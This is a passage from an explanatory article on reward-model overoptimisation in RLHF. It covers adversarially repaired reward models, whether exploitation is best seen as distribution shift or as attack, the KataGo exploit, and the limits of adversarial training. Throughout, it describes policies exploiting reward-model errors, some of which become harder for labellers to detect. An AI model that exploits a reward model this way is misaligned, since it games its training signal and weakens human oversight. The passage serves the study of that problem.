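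The repair also helped in ordinary RLHF. Policies trained on the repaired reward model stayed better than the initial policy for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on a conventional one. In the synthetic setting, the best gold reward rose only slightly, so the main benefit was a later and smaller decline. The whole procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for conventional RLHF.

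The repair made training more stable, but this could not have been inferred from the reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, which rose only from 83.3 to 84.0.

Adding more than about 1,000 attack pairs made the final policy worse. The researchers suspect that the reward model overfitted to the attacks because they were too similar to one another. Such similarity would also be a reason for caution about the attack's failure after two rounds, since an attacker that keeps producing the same few kinds of answer may stop succeeding while other errors remain.

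Bukharin and colleagues tested the repaired reward models with reinforcement learning, both in ordinary training and in repeated attacks, but not with best-of-n or gradient ascent on the inputs. Best-of-n might benefit little from the repair, because the initial policy rarely writes the kinds of answer that the attacker had to learn. For gradient ascent, the two-number Gaussian model from earlier shows how a repair could replace one error with its opposite. Its reward model wrongly rewards a large v, so gradient ascent raises v to 2.29. If retraining on this failure changes the slope in v from 1 to −1, gradient ascent over the same distance lowers v to −2.29, and the gold reward is again about −50. A second round of retraining, with examples of both errors, would push the slope toward zero and fix the problem. But someone has to run gradient ascent again to find the second error, because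 a policy that rarely varies in v would take very many samples to reveal it.

The experiments also suggest why ensembles help more in some cases than in others. Disagreement between the two reward models had almost no correlation with the gold reward on ordinary answers (−0.05), but a strong negative correlation on the attacker's answers (−0.70). Penalising disagreement may therefore add noise while a policy is still writing ordinary answers and become useful as its answers grow stranger. Coste and colleagues' good results with best-of-n are consistent with this, because the best of 12,500 draws is unlikely to be an ordinary answer.

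### Distribution shift or adversarial attack?

AI safety researchers disagree about how much robustness a reward model needs. Some see overoptimisation as a problem of distribution shift, in which the policy's outputs change, so the reward model needs fresh data. Others compare training to an adversarial attack that will keep finding new errors faster than people can correct them.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, argues for the second view. RLHF trains a policy to score higher, whether through better answers or through errors in the reward model. The essay therefore rates the risk of exploitation as high for reinforcement learning on a learned reward model, and as low to medium for imitation learning and for tools that evaluate a system without training it. New human feedback can correct the reward model during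 training, but the policy may find exploits faster than people can respond.

Much of the essay's evidence comes from image classifiers, which remain vulnerable after years of work on defences. Many attacks on classifiers use input gradients, so they are weak evidence about what a policy would find from scores alone. A closer comparison is an attack on KataGo, a superhuman Go program whose strong average performance did not protect it from a policy trained to beat it. Researchers trained the policy with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of the program.

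Defenders of the first view reply that RLHF only needs a reward model that is right about the current policy's outputs for long enough to improve the policy a little. If the policy finds an exploit, the exploit appears in the outputs that people label next, and the retrained reward model stops rewarding it. On this view, poor robustness only means that training needs more human labels.

Optimisation makes some errors much easier to find. If a flaw appears in one output in 1,000 and outscores everything else, the chance of seeing it among ten ordinary outputs is about 1%. With best-of-1,000, 63% of results contain the flaw, so the chance of seeing it among ten results is 99.995%, assuming different prompts with the same flaw rate. Policy gradients can make an exploit just as conspicuous. As long as people can recognise the problem, a few labels on optimised outputs are more useful than thousands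 on ordinary ones.

The number of labels needed depends on how many exploits there are and how well each correction generalises. Supporters of the attack view accept that the problem in ordinary RLHF is sample efficiency, but argue that the difference in sample efficiency could be exponential. In the Gaussian model with 100 off-data directions, a large positive or negative value along any of them ruins the output. A linear reward model has only one slope for each direction, so 200 comparisons, two per direction, are enough to bring all the wrong slopes to zero. A more flexible network might learn from each correction only that one particular combination of positive and negative values is bad. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, such combinations, which is far too many to correct one at a time.

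Real reward models lie somewhere between these extremes, and the evidence is limited. The attack in Adv-RM stopped working after two rounds, which suggests that corrections generalise well against that attacker. But Gao and colleagues' untested formula for repeated retraining implies diminishing returns. For a fixed total distance, each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount of gold reward, so going from 16 rounds to 32 adds only as much as going from one to two.

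Another weakness of retraining is that the policy may already have learned an exploit by the time people correct it. Later training may remove the exploit, or it may only make the exploit harder to detect. One proposed remedy is to train a trial policy, collect human feedback on its outputs, retrain the reward model and then return the policy to its earlier state before continuing. The final policy would then never be rewarded for exploits that people had caught in the trial. This would need more labels and computation than ordinary RLHF, and the extra amount would measure how much poor robustness matters.

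The case for retraining assumes that the developer keeps the same optimiser and needs only the finished policy. In that case, errors the policy never reached do no harm. But developers often reuse a reward model. They may publish it for others to train on, use it to choose among answers after training, or build a gradient-guided search around it. Labels on one policy's outputs do not show how the reward model will behave in these uses. The case for retraining also assumes that people can judge the outputs. If an exploit fools the labellers, more labels will reinforce it, whichever search found it.

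### Does a safe system need an adversary-proof standard?

Some researchers question whether safety should depend on adversarial robustness. They argue that if a system is trying to break its own safety properties, something has already gone wrong, and designers should avoid building such a system rather than prepare for its attacks.

The usual answer is that an optimiser can act like an adversary without hostile intent. If an agent generates plans, scores them with a learned value function and carries out the one with the highest score, its planner will tend to find plans that the value function overrates, because they score highly. Critics reply that a capable agent need not plan that way. It could pursue familiar goals by methods that have worked before, and avoid plans whose main attraction is an implausibly high score.

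The two sides assume different searches. An agent that ranks a few plans from a well-behaved source is close to best-of-n with a small n, and its value function can have many errors that never matter. An agent that changes its plans step by step to raise the score is closer to policy gradients or gradient ascent, and needs a much more reliable value function. Restricting the search protects against errors in the value function, but it may also keep the agent from finding good but unusual plans.

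### Adversarial training and its blind spots

*Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a 2024 essay, similarly argues that a function that is right almost all the time on natural inputs is not safe to use in an enormous search for unnatural ones. The essay treats whether this can be fixed as a crux between the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. In 2018, Yudkowsky expected learned functions to keep "weird squiggles" that a powerful intelligence could find, however much computing power went into removing these errors. Christiano thought adversarial training would probably make image classifiers robust, but only with larger networks and more data.

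The essay leans toward Christiano's view because of later results with images. In one experiment, Madry and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits on adversarial examples. Fooling the classifier then required much larger changes to the image, and many of these made sense to people, such as deleting part of the loop of a 9 to make a 7 or a 4.

Gaziv and colleagues trained photograph classifiers to resist changes of length up to 10, then searched for changes of up to 30 that altered the classifiers' answers. The distance between two typical photographs was about 130. These changes also altered what people reported seeing in brief glimpses, but random changes of length 30 did not. For these classifiers, the gradient search had shifted from finding meaningless noise toward finding changes that people could understand.

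If adversarial training had the same effect on reward models, input gradients would find more readable failures, but the training would not guarantee safety against other searches. As the essay notes, Madry and colleagues acknowledged that their classifiers remained vulnerable to attacks that used second derivatives and to some that used no gradients. A classifier can therefore resist the gradient search used in its training and still fail against a search that uses less information. Similarly, the rippled reward in the Gaussian model stopped gradient ascent but not policy gradients.

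Adversarial training also needs correct labels for the new examples. With pictures, researchers can usually assume that a barely visible change leaves the correct label the same. A commenter on the essay pointed out that they can't rely on this when judging how good an arbitrary situation is. The assumption also fails for text, where adding the word "not" can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Someone then has to judge each new example, and a search could exploit human blind spots too.
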